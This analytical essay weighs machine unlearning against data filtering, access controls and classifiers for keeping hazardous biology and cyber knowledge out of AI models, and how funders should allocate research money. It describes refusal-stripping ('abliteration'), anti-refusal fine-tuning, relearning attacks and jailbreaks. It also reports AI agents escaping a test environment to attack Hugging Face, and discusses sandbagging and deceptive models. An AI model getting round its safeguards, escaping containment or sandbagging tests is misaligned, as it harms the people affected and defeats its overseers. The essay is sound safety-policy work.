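| Access for vetted users | Pose as a legitimate user, or take over an account | Only if the service includes fine-tuning | Nothing in the full version, some protection in the public one |
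| Private weights that someone steals | The same as with downloadable weights | Yes | A delay, once the service's safeguards no longer apply |

### Downloadable weights

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it on any data they choose. They can also run it without the classifiers that check requests and answers on the developer's service. These classifiers are separate programs, and Maiwald and colleagues point out that a user can remove them. Once people have copies of the model, the developer can't recall them or repair a weakness in them.

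People who want an open model with fewer safeguards can strip out its refusals, which is easier than relearning. The Financial Times did this to Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, using a free tool called Heretic (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times). Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads between them. He said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

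These are Weidmann's own figures, and one person can download many models, but the figures are consistent with a count from another source. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models altered by abliteration, the technique that Heretic automates, up from about 600 in 2024. The Financial Times and the AI safety company Alice also found that altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons and malware, though this is weaker evidence than an expert's judgment that the answers would help an attacker.

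Stripping refusals is easy because the model already has the knowledge. Refusal is one general behaviour that covers many subjects, and abliteration largely removes it by adjusting the weights. This requires no text on the forbidden subject and no understanding of it, so a single tool can work on many different models. Knowledge missing from a filtered model consists of many separate facts, so restoring it requires finding a suitable dataset for each missing subject and training the model on it.

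Suppressed knowledge is closer to refusal in this respect. Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the knowledge RMU had suppressed by removing directions from a model's activations, which is broadly the same kind of change as abliteration. Unlearning might stop someone who uses only today's refusal-stripping tools. But if many developers released unlearned models, toolmakers would have a reason to automate that recovery too.

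#### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for giving the desired kind of answer.

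In the first stage, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it in biology, using specialist questions and a web browser, and separately in cyber security, using 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the rough expert baseline of 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to web browsing and to the removal of refusals, which gave access to abilities the model already had.

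The cyber training achieved little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It had never refused these tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

OpenAI compared the results with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at that level can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. On four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average, and gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 model with browsing. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the original gpt-oss. These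 results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Wallace and colleagues left out an important test for judging removal methods. They did not try training the model on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's pretraining data, though they acknowledge that this might have produced further gains. O'Brien and colleagues ran this relearning attack on their own filtered models. Without it, the study can't show how well OpenAI's filter resists a determined attacker.

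OpenAI had also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues gave anti-refusal training to both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut this way. The two then did about equally well in biology. This suggests that halving the data is too mild to remove much knowledge, though the models may have differed in other ways. The result is not evidence against stricter filters, which try to remove nearly everything on the subject.

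Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, raised a different objection to filtering. He told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could leave a model "naive" and unable to detect malicious use. The worry is reasonable for a closed service, where the model's judgment is one of the safeguards. It matters much less for open weights, because anyone planning to misuse the model can remove its refusals whether or not it can detect malicious requests.

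### A service that offers fine-tuning

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own data without handing over the weights. Relearning is still possible, but the provider can inspect the data, test the customised copy before the customer uses it, and monitor what the customer asks it.

Inspecting customers' training data works poorly if unlearning has only suppressed the model's hazardous knowledge, because unrelated, harmless-looking text can undo a method such as RMU. Repeating the unlearning after each customer's training, as Li and colleagues proposed, would add to the cost of every customised model. It could also weaken the capabilities the customer paid for, especially if the customer develops vaccines.

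Pretraining data filtering fits this mode better, because an attacker would need to upload text on the missing subject, which the provider has a reasonable chance of noticing. An attacker could try to disguise the text or spread it over several accounts, but either takes more skill than uploading ordinary English.

Testing the customised copy could help with either kind of model. A provider could ask it a set of questions on hazardous subjects and compare its score with the original's. A large increase would be a reason to withhold the copy, even if the uploaded data looked harmless. This would work best if the customer can't see the questions, because someone who knew them could train the copy to get them wrong.

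### A plain service

Because outsiders can't train the model, suppression could be enough if it withstands prompts, which the results from TOFU give some reason to doubt.

The provider also has alternatives to unlearning here. It can screen what users send and what the model answers, look for suspicious patterns across conversations, and ban accounts. It can change these safeguards without altering the model and relax them for particular customers, whereas unlearning changes the model for everyone, including a medical student with an ordinary question about viruses.

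Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* shows that classifiers can catch restricted requests but also interrupt harmless ones. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 detect a restricted request, they usually pass it to one of the company's less capable Opus models. Anthropic says harmless questions on elementary biology and medicine trigger its latest biology safeguards 85% less often than those it launched with Fable 5. It also expects about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions in an average coding session. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change, since Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them.

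Professional biologists gain less, because Anthropic still redirects requests about life sciences research and development. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, which gives a rough idea of what an honest researcher loses. That researcher could lose even more with an unlearned model, since RMU also damaged knowledge of ordinary virology.

Unlearning may still be useful as a second barrier. Suppose that each attempt to extract hazardous information carries a probability $q$ of getting the account banned. The chance of making $n$ attempts without a ban is

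$$(1-q)^n$$

With a hypothetical $q$ of 5%, an attacker who needs two attempts avoids a ban 90% of the time, while one who needs 20 avoids it 36% of the time. Suppression that a patient attacker can get past could therefore still be useful, because it forces the attacker to make more attempts while the provider is monitoring.

Two things weaken this argument. First, attackers can open new accounts, and Anthropic describes operators who use thousands of fake ones to copy its models' abilities. Second, the barriers may fail together, since a prompt that disguises a question about a pathogen well enough to pass a classifier might also avoid the wording that the unlearning covered. Before adding unlearning to a service, a provider should test it with the classifiers switched on and count the extra attacks it stops, because testing the model alone would overstate what unlearning adds.

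### Access for vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI now limit which customers can use their models' most dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic used the same arrangement on 1 September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its system card describes as two configurations of one model (Anthropic, 2026).

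Mythos 5.1 has one access programme for cyber security and another, developed with the US government, for the life sciences. A biologist in the second programme gets safeguards designed for professional research, while the restrictions on other subjects stay in place. This limits the damage an impostor could do with an approved account.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cyber security. OpenAI says one way to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI released Astra broadly in September, but said that the model's most advanced cyber capabilities would go first to a group of testers, and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

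Removing hazardous knowledge from a single shared model would defeat the purpose of these programmes, because the vetted users need the capability. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep it. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. A developer in this position would apply unlearning only to the public version, or train the hazardous knowledge into a removable part of the model and leave that part out of the version for ordinary customers.

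Someone who gets past Fable 5.1's safeguards reaches the same model that Anthropic offers to vetted users. If the public version were a separate model that really lacked the hazardous knowledge, a jailbreak would gain that person much less. Anthropic says that its tests, including some by outside organisations, have not found a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. If that remains true, the extra protection may not justify the cost of maintaining two versions.

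Vetting also hinders legitimate researchers. At launch, only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic had not yet opened enrolment to the wider life-science community. A small laboratory abroad may do equally valuable work but have no way to apply. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

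Monitoring can also conflict with privacy. Anthropic plans to let business customers keep their data on cloud systems they control, where by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This protects trade secrets, but the review works less well if the suspicious user is in charge of it.

### Private weights that someone steals

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can do everything someone with an open model can do, because the provider's classifiers, monitoring and bans no longer apply. Only safeguards in the weights remain. The risk of theft is the best reason for a company with good classifiers to care about removing hazardous knowledge as well.

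The risk of weight theft is a limited reason for unlearning, because the thief is unlikely to be an amateur. Anyone capable of stealing weights from a leading AI company probably also has enough compute for relearning, which on present evidence takes little. If the thief sold or published the weights, unlearning would do more against the people who obtained them, but only until one of them shared a copy with the knowledge restored.

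Keeping a full version for vetted users creates another problem, because a thief would try to steal that version. If the two versions share one set of weights, anyone who steals those weights gets the full version. If the hazardous knowledge is confined to a removable part of the model, the developer could store that part separately under tighter security, and a thief who copied only the rest would have to rebuild the missing knowledge.

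An attacker may also be able to copy some of a model's abilities without stealing it, by training a second model on its answers, often collected through fake accounts. Anthropic treats this practice, called distillation, as a safety risk because the copier can release the abilities without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has also made one well-known distillation technique harder to use. Suppression may be more useful against distillation than against theft, because a distiller sees only the model's answers and learns little from knowledge that the model never expresses.

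### Restricting data as well as models

Research money could also go towards better vetting and control of access. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only some of this is likely to go towards preventing misuse, since the lab will also use AI to develop medicines and vaccines. RAND, a research organisation cited in the article, warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI. It recommends combining access restriction with screening of precursors, misuse detection, deterrence and response.

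Access to data can be restricted too. If only approved researchers could obtain the most dangerous material, relearning would become harder in every model that lacks it, whereas restricting access to one company's model does nothing about other companies' models.

This could matter most for specialised biological models, which are small enough that computing power is a weak barrier. Fine-tuning a fairly small model on detailed genomic or structural data can produce strong design abilities. In Wallace and colleagues' study of a general-purpose model, assembling some of the biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would probably have, so data may be an obstacle for less skilled attackers.

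The main limitation of data controls is that they come too late for material already public, such as the viral sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used. They are more likely to work for data that laboratories have not yet produced or published, such as new measurements of how mutations change a dangerous virus. Even then, a rule that covered only viral data could fall short, because training on measurements of non-viral proteins closed much of the filtered model's deficit on viral ones.

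Controls would also slow legitimate research. Vaccine developers need much of the same data, and other scientists need it to check published results. Approval takes time and favours large institutions with staff to handle applications. The case for control is strongest for small, clearly dangerous datasets that few people need, and much weaker for general virology data. O'Brien and colleagues' idea of a restricted library for trusted users could reduce the burden on researchers.

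### The dispute over open weights

Defenders of open weights point out that restrictions can shut out the people who most need a capability. Their best recent example is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's AI agents attacked in the summer of 2026 after escaping a test environment. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j says that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. If he is right, restrictions kept a legitimate defender from using those frontier models during an attack.

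Another argument for open release, made by Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, is that outsiders can find and fix flaws in models they can inspect. This has some force for ordinary security problems but less for hazardous knowledge, because a corrected version doesn't change the copies people already have. However, independent research needs models that outsiders can alter. Deeb and Roger, Hu and colleagues, and most others who exposed the weaknesses of unlearning ran their attacks on downloadable models. Smaller or older models were enough for most of that work, so it is a stronger reason to have some open models than to release every new one.

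In an NPR report carried by WXXI News, Weidmann objected that a small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that limiting unrestricted models to the powerful would "lock in power structure forever". He is right that vetting gives companies and governments considerable control over who can do certain research. But his argument is stronger for controversial opinions than for weapons knowledge, because giving everyone access to weapons knowledge also gives it to the few people who want to kill at random.

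Both sides also have money at stake. Cybernews reports that the European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its head of international business said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". These interests are a reason to look for evidence from outside the industry, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

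Evidence of misuse is still patchy, partly because developers can't see what people do with a downloaded model. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This shows that criminals use open models, but not how much less they would have achieved with other tools.

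### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting one closed model protects people only until a comparable open model appears. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap on that index was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

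The lag varies by model and by subject. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6's score is considerably uncertain, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The index measures general ability, so open models may be further behind, or closer, in hazardous biology.

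A four-month delay could be useful in cyber security. Defenders with early access can look for flaws in their software and fix them before attackers have an equally capable open model. There are fewer quick fixes in biology. Developing a vaccine or improving hospital ventilation usually takes much longer, so a short delay helps mainly if people use it to put other safeguards in place. If open developers have been relying on distillation to catch up, making it harder might lengthen the delay.

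The delay would be longer if open developers also held back, and some have begun to. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before releasing them, and that Alibaba launched its newest flagship without publishing the weights. China's commerce ministry has proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The timing of such rules matters because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

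DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026 by publishing a policy on when it will release weights (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek will assess releasing a model for download separately from offering it through its own service. It plans to test models it may release for download with the service's protections switched off, which is closer to what an attacker would have.

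The policy has three levels, according to Inc. Russia. Level 1 covers models that are weaker than the best open models in a given area of risk, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons. Level 2 covers models that match or beat the best open models but remain behind the best closed ones. Releasing them requires further assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee. Level 3 covers models that match the best closed models in any of these areas. DeepSeek must show an adequate safety margin before publishing the weights of a Level 3 model. Otherwise, it must delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities.

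These thresholds move as other companies' models improve. A model four months behind the closed frontier would normally fall into Level 2, however dangerous it was. A capability that was too dangerous to publish in January could therefore no longer fall under the strictest rule by May, though the Level 2 checks might still stop its release.

OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss has the same weakness, because it gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much the model would add to what was already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could gradually reach high or critical risk even if no single release made a large difference. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was almost 11 points above gpt-oss-120b on Epoch AI's index, so the reassuring results of August 2025 are weak evidence about current open models.

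Of the options on DeepSeek's list, limiting particular abilities before publishing the weights depends most on removal research. It would let an open developer keep most of a model's benefits while leaving out, for example, detailed help with pathogens. But if the developer only suppresses those abilities, an attacker can restore them soon after the release, and the developer will have published a dangerous model believing it was safe.

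## Whether to move research money away from unlearning

A developer who wants to limit dangerous abilities before publishing a model's weights needs a method that lasts, and unlearning has not yet supplied one. A funder might conclude that the research money belongs elsewhere. The argument runs like this:

1. The aim is to deny dangerous capabilities durably to people who would misuse them.
2. Attackers can cheaply reverse unlearning that a developer applies after training.
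3. Pretraining data filtering withstands far more.
4. A unit of funding therefore buys more durable denial if it goes to filtering.

Unlearning's current failures count against a research grant only as far as they predict future ones, because a funder is paying for the chance of something better later. A developer deciding whether to rely on unlearning, by contrast, needs to know what works today.

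### Whether durable denial is the only aim

Durable denial is the right aim for a funder worried about misuse. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) also addresses the danger of a model that works against its own developers. It proposes removing virology from such a model, along with facts about the AI lab's staff, known software vulnerabilities and descriptions of how a deceptive model could gain power. A model that has no knowledge of biology can't easily threaten people with a pathogen. If 90% of the software flaws a model has learned about are fake, trying to exploit one would probably expose it.

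Nobody runs a relearning attack in this scenario, so the dollar cost of recovery hardly matters. It is more important that the knowledge is gone, because Roger worries that a misaligned model could find and use knowledge that was only hidden. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, likewise suggest removing a model's knowledge of its own situation, partly to reveal patterns of misbehaviour.

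Current methods are no better suited to this aim, since they mostly hide knowledge. But a funder who shares Roger's concern has a reason to support research on real removal, regardless of an attacker's resources. Roger doesn't expect the protection to last indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable model could work out the missing facts.

### Whether future methods will fail too

Today's methods are clearly easy to reverse. Roger considers them much closer to refusal training than to removal. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), Timothy Qian and colleagues hypothesise that leading methods add a single inhibitor, a mechanism that blocks the knowledge in certain contexts. Fine-tuning on a few of the removed facts would disable this inhibitor, which would explain why the rest of the facts come back too.

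If that is right, researchers could try to build several separate inhibitors, so that breaking one would leave the others in place. An attacker might then need more data or time, but the knowledge would still be in the weights. In the discussion under his essay, Roger calls resistance to fine-tuning hopeless against someone with full access to the weights and decent resources. He reports that one such defence, TAR, failed when the attacker used LoRA. He expects its developers could adapt it to LoRA, but he isn't reassured by a defence that doesn't carry over from one kind of fine-tuning to another.

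Roger is more hopeful about removal. One way to attempt it is to train the model on false versions of the hazardous facts, so that it can't tell which version is true. The simplest form of this failed in his experiments with Deeb, and he also warns that the false facts could mislead honest users and that outsiders could compile a list of them. Another way is to use interpretability, the study of what a model's internal parts do, to reverse the process by which the model memorised a document. Roger says he has no specific proposal for doing this.

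Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that technical solutions were unlikely to improve significantly soon. They have mostly been right so far, since relearning attacks still work on methods published in 2026. The best evidence for Roger's view is the experiment with invented birthdays, but the methods that worked there failed on facts learned in pretraining.

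Two years of such results justify pessimism about new loss functions that lower the probability of hazardous answers or scramble activations. They are weaker evidence against removing knowledge by other means, for which there are fewer results. Funders need to take this difference into account, but a developer choosing safeguards for a release can ignore it because neither kind of method is ready.

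### How far ahead filtering is

Filtering holds up better against relearning attacks than unlearning does. The difference can be large as a ratio, but it is small in absolute terms, since undoing a filter can still cost less than $100. In Rathi and Radford's tests of document filters, even the ratio was small.

Bogen and colleagues argue that leaving data out of training doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce something similar, a problem for filtering as much as for unlearning. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs in which he appears, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Similarly, a filter that removes papers on a pathogen may leave passages in textbooks, news reports and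 reviews from which a large model could piece together much of the content.

Roger similarly worries that a filter might have to remove a great deal to stop a large model from guessing the forbidden facts, which could damage the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. He adds that the developer must succeed on the first try, because experiments on small models won't fully predict what a large one will learn. Later experiments are somewhat reassuring, since the effect of filtering grew with model size in both medicine and virology. But the largest of those models had only three billion parameters, so the worry still applies to leading commercial models.

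In 2024, Deeb and Roger dismissed filtering pretraining data as impractical because the datasets are so large and pretraining would have to be run again. O'Brien and colleagues have since shown that filtering adds less than 1% to the compute needed for training. That answers the objection for future models, but an existing model would still have to be pretrained again.

### What a grant buys

Even if filtering is the better safeguard, research on it may not be better value for money. Training one model like those of O'Brien and colleagues costs about $75,000 in computing, and a fair comparison also needs an unfiltered model, so a million dollars would cover the computing for six comparisons. But an unlearning researcher can download a trained model and alter it for a few dollars.

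Cheap experiments are worth little if they keep producing methods that fail in the same way. But the same funding pays for many more experiments in the cheaper field, so comparing how well the two safeguards resist attack can't settle which research to fund.

It also isn't clear that filtering lacks money. The big developers that already filter their training data can afford to improve their filters themselves, so a grant to help one build a filter it would have built anyway would achieve almost nothing. But they haven't supplied public evidence, so a grant for an open experiment on a larger model, with the removal rates and attack results published, could be very useful.

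The argument also assumes that filtering is the only alternative. Poor results from unlearning are a reason to cut its funding, but they don't show where the money should go. Research on removable model parts, request screening and data access controls competes for the same grants, and for a closed-weight service some of these methods may protect better than filtering.

### Reasons to keep some funding for unlearning

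A developer can apply unlearning after training, so it can address hazards discovered late. Barez and colleagues expect such discoveries to be common. They argue that deciding what to remove takes several rounds, as people find new ways a harmful capability can appear. A developer can afford to repeat fine-tuning several times, but not pretraining. Bogen and colleagues say retraining today's largest models is often prohibitively expensive, partly because it discards all the earlier training.

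The advantage of late removal is smaller than it looks. Barez and colleagues warn that each new round further degrades a model the previous round damaged. Late removal is also useful mainly for closed-weight services and models awaiting release, because it doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

Another argument for unlearning is that some capabilities don't come from any particular text, so a developer can't prevent them by leaving documents out of the training data. Barez and colleagues point out that a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a harmful ability, for example by building a security exploit from basic programming concepts. The same applies to abilities a model gains through reinforcement learning.

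This is a sound point about the limits of filtering, but it gives little reason to favor unlearning. Barez and colleagues themselves use it to argue against unlearning, since a method that deletes facts has no obvious target when the danger lies in their combination. Roger is more optimistic. He thinks most skills depend on specific information, as writing Python depends on knowing its syntax, and that a developer could remove this information like any other. For laboratory work, that information would include a good deal of ordinary biology. Leaving hacking tasks out of reinforcement learning is probably easier than removing hacking skills afterwards, though a model may also learn them from harmless programming tasks.

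The case for unlearning in closed-weight services is that it adds a layer of protection. Bogen and colleagues give this idea some support, suggesting that many people who ask for removal really want certain outputs suppressed. They also note that an output filter has to contain information about the forbidden material in order to recognise it. The service therefore still contains some of the knowledge, but this seems tolerable because a classifier that can recognise a dangerous protocol is much less useful to an attacker than a model that can write one.

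Roger's most distinctive argument is about how a developer could show that a model can't help with a biological weapon. The developer has to rule out the possibility that the testers failed to draw the ability out, or that the model was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Roger and Deeb's test with held-out facts helps with both problems. Its fine-tuning pushes the model to answer as well as it can, so a low score afterwards is good evidence that the knowledge is missing.

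The inference holds only if the developer removed the knowledge rather than just making the model hard to fine-tune. Roger describes a hypothetical method that blocks hazardous knowledge unless the prompt contains a password, with a block that nobody can undo by fine-tuning. The model would pass the test with all its knowledge intact. Success at tamper resistance would therefore make removal harder to verify. A funder who supports both lines of research should require separate evidence for removal, such as a comparison with a model that never saw the data.

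This argument also supports funding tests more than unlearning methods. The same test works on a model trained on filtered data, and a developer would have as much reason to run it on that model as on an unlearned one.

### Aims that deletion cannot serve

Bogen and colleagues have deeper doubts, which would remain even if developers could delete data perfectly. Knowledge of how to synthesise a toxic molecule is not confined to documents that a developer could delete from a training set. High-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and nobody wants a model that lacks this knowledge.

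They also separate what a model can produce from what people do with it. Suppose a user already has a recipe for a dangerous substance and asks the model to explain the hard parts, or lacks only the details of a single reaction, which are harmless by themselves. A model with no forbidden knowledge could give either answer. Reducing the expertise a task requires, which is the worrying property here, is even the purpose of some useful systems, such as models that suggest new molecules for drug discovery.

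Bogen and colleagues compare the hope for a model that can do "everything but X" to what the computer scientist Ed Felten calls the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer. No simple change to a PC would stop people from using it for fraud while leaving it useful for everything else. They give a toaster as an example of a machine that can't design a bioweapon but also can't do much besides make toast.

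Barez and colleagues add that removing knowledge can damage safety. A model with knowledge of a type of security flaw removed may write code that contains that flaw. They also suggest that a model that has lost one route to making a chemical might find another that is harder to detect. They present no experiment showing this, so it is best treated as a hypothesis to test.

One reply is that some hazardous knowledge can be separated from the rest. Bogen and colleagues accept that developers could leave out certain data that are dangerous in themselves, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. Rare details like this may also resist relearning best, if the results of Hu and colleagues' experiment with repeated names apply here. Deletion would then work best on the facts whose removal harms science least. The right target would be a short list of such facts, and funders should be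 sceptical of proposals to remove all of "virology".

Another reply is that no safeguard has to be perfect. Bogen and colleagues advise judges and policymakers to expect reasonable effort from developers, not perfect results. This standard suits privacy and copyright, where an occasional failure does limited harm and a court can order compensation. It suits weapons less well, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Still, a safeguard that stops some attackers is worth having if it doesn't cost too much or encourage a developer to release something it would otherwise have held back.

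These doubts apply to filtering as much as to unlearning, since both are attempts to delete knowledge. If the doubts are justified, money should move away from deletion altogether and towards controlling who uses a model and for what. Barez and colleagues observe that detailed information about a vulnerability is appropriate for a security professional but dangerous in other hands. Only a safeguard that takes the user into account can make that distinction, and it will do so imperfectly. Roger thinks that probably nothing can help a model serve students practising on hacking puzzles while refusing criminals, because users' intentions are so hard to know.

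Safeguards around a model can't be relied on when its weights are open, because whoever runs the model can leave them out. A developer of a capable model therefore has little choice but to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights or not publish them. This is the best reason to keep funding deletion in some form, despite its limits.

### What funders and institutes support

Barez and colleagues come closest to a recommendation. They want future work to identify cases where unlearning can remove data effectively, and to develop alternatives for controlling capabilities. They favor other approaches for hazardous capabilities, though their paper can seem to support more unlearning research because its title mentions open problems.

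Two of its co-authors, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal, list the UK AI Security Institute as an affiliation. Researchers from the institute also worked on the protein-filtering study, and its website presents Feng and colleagues' criticism of unlearning tests. People at the institute have evidently worked on several sides of the question, but affiliations are only weak evidence of how an institution divides its budget.

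Official assessments have been more favorable to unlearning. Bogen and colleagues quote the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), which suggested that unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for making weapons. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern, and they are the attackers current unlearning is least likely to stop.

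Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work on each approach, in full-time equivalents:

| Approach | Estimated staff | Funders named | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 10–50 | Coefficient Giving, MacArthur Foundation, UK and Canadian AI safety institutes, companies such as Microsoft and Google | 18 |
| Data filtering | 10–50 | Anthropic, various academics | 4 |
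| Classifiers, monitors and similar safeguards | Over 100 | Most of the big laboratories | 6 |

The estimates are too rough to show that unlearning gets too much money. They put 10 to 50 people in each field, so there could be five times as many working on unlearning as on filtering, or the reverse. Arb Research's reviewers say they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. They left out most work on misuse and policy, so the table has little information on access restriction. They give no funding figures for unlearning or filtering, and staff numbers are a poor substitute when one field needs much more computing than the other.

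The "unlearning" label is also too broad to decide what to cut. Four of the 18 outputs under unlearning are interventions during pretraining, including gradient routing and selective gradient masking. Others are attacks or critiques, including the papers by Barez and colleagues and by Bogen and colleagues. A funder who cut everything with "unlearning" in its description would lose some of the most promising alternatives and much of the evidence that unlearning doesn't work.

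Roger's essay shows the same overlap, since pretraining data filtering is one of his hopes for getting information out of the weights. Someone could accept his whole case and still move money from post-training methods to filtering.

### Average and marginal value

A funder deciding where to send the next grant needs to know what that grant will add. The average value of past work in a field can be a misleading guide. Let $V_U(x)$ be the total safety benefit of spending $x$ on unlearning research, and $V_F(y)$ the benefit of spending $y$ on filtering research. Moving a small amount from unlearning to filtering helps if

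$$V_F'(y) > V_U'(x)$$

where the prime marks the benefit of the next dollar. The averages, $V_U(x)/x$ and $V_F(y)/y$, can rank the two fields the other way round, as these invented figures show:

| | Spending so far | Total benefit | Average per $1 million | Benefit of the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | $20 million | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Filtering | $5 million | 15 | 3 | 2 |

Unlearning has been the better investment in this example, but the next million should go to filtering. Conversely, if filtering had been more useful on average but companies were already funding its best projects, a new grant might achieve more in unlearning.

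The inequality also limits how much money to move. As a funder shifts money from unlearning to filtering, the best filtering projects get funded and the next dollar there achieves less, while only the better unlearning projects remain. The funder should stop when the next dollar would achieve as much in either field, which will usually happen before unlearning has lost all its funding.

The value of a safety grant also depends on what other funders support. Barez and colleagues note that unlearning research has focused mainly on privacy and data removal. Funders interested in those goals would continue to pay for new methods even if every safety funder left, so a safety grant for one more general-purpose method probably adds little. But privacy research may not solve the safety problem, because a method can pass a privacy test built on a few invented biographies and still leave in place the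 large body of virology a model learned in pretraining.

Safety money is therefore most likely to make a difference in the work that privacy funders have least reason to support. This includes relearning attacks on proxies for hazardous knowledge, tests that use facts learned in pretraining, and attempts to remove knowledge well enough to pass those tests. Most of this work needs only downloadable models and modest computing.

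On the present evidence, safety funders have good reason to stop paying for post-training methods whose main result is a lower benchmark score. Public filtering experiments on larger models and research on removable model parts are strong candidates for that money. A smaller budget for removal research still makes sense, as long as grants require researchers to work as hard at attacking their own methods as at developing them.

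## Results that would reverse the judgment

Moving safety money from unlearning to filtering depends on a judgment about which methods can work, and new evidence could show that judgment to be wrong. A funder can prepare by deciding in advance which results would change the allocation and how much it is worth paying to get them sooner.

### What a test is worth before anyone runs it

Evidence is useful to a funder only if it could change what the funder does. The value of information is the expected value of choosing after seeing the result, minus the value of the best choice made now. If $a$ is an option, $s$ is the unknown fact and $V(a,s)$ is the payoff, then for a test that reveals $s$ with certainty

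$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\max_a V(a,s)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_s\big[V(a,s)\big]$$

These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose unlearning research has a value of 10 if durable removal is feasible and 1 if it isn't, while filtering research has a value of 3 either way. If there is a 15% chance that durable removal is feasible, the expected value of unlearning research is $0.15 \times 10 + 0.85 \times 1 = 2.35$, which is less than filtering's 3. A perfect test of feasibility would let the funder choose unlearning when removal is feasible and filtering when it isn't, raising the expected value to $0.15 \times 10 + 0.85 \times 3 = 4.05$. The test is worth the difference, $4.05 - 3 = 1.05$.

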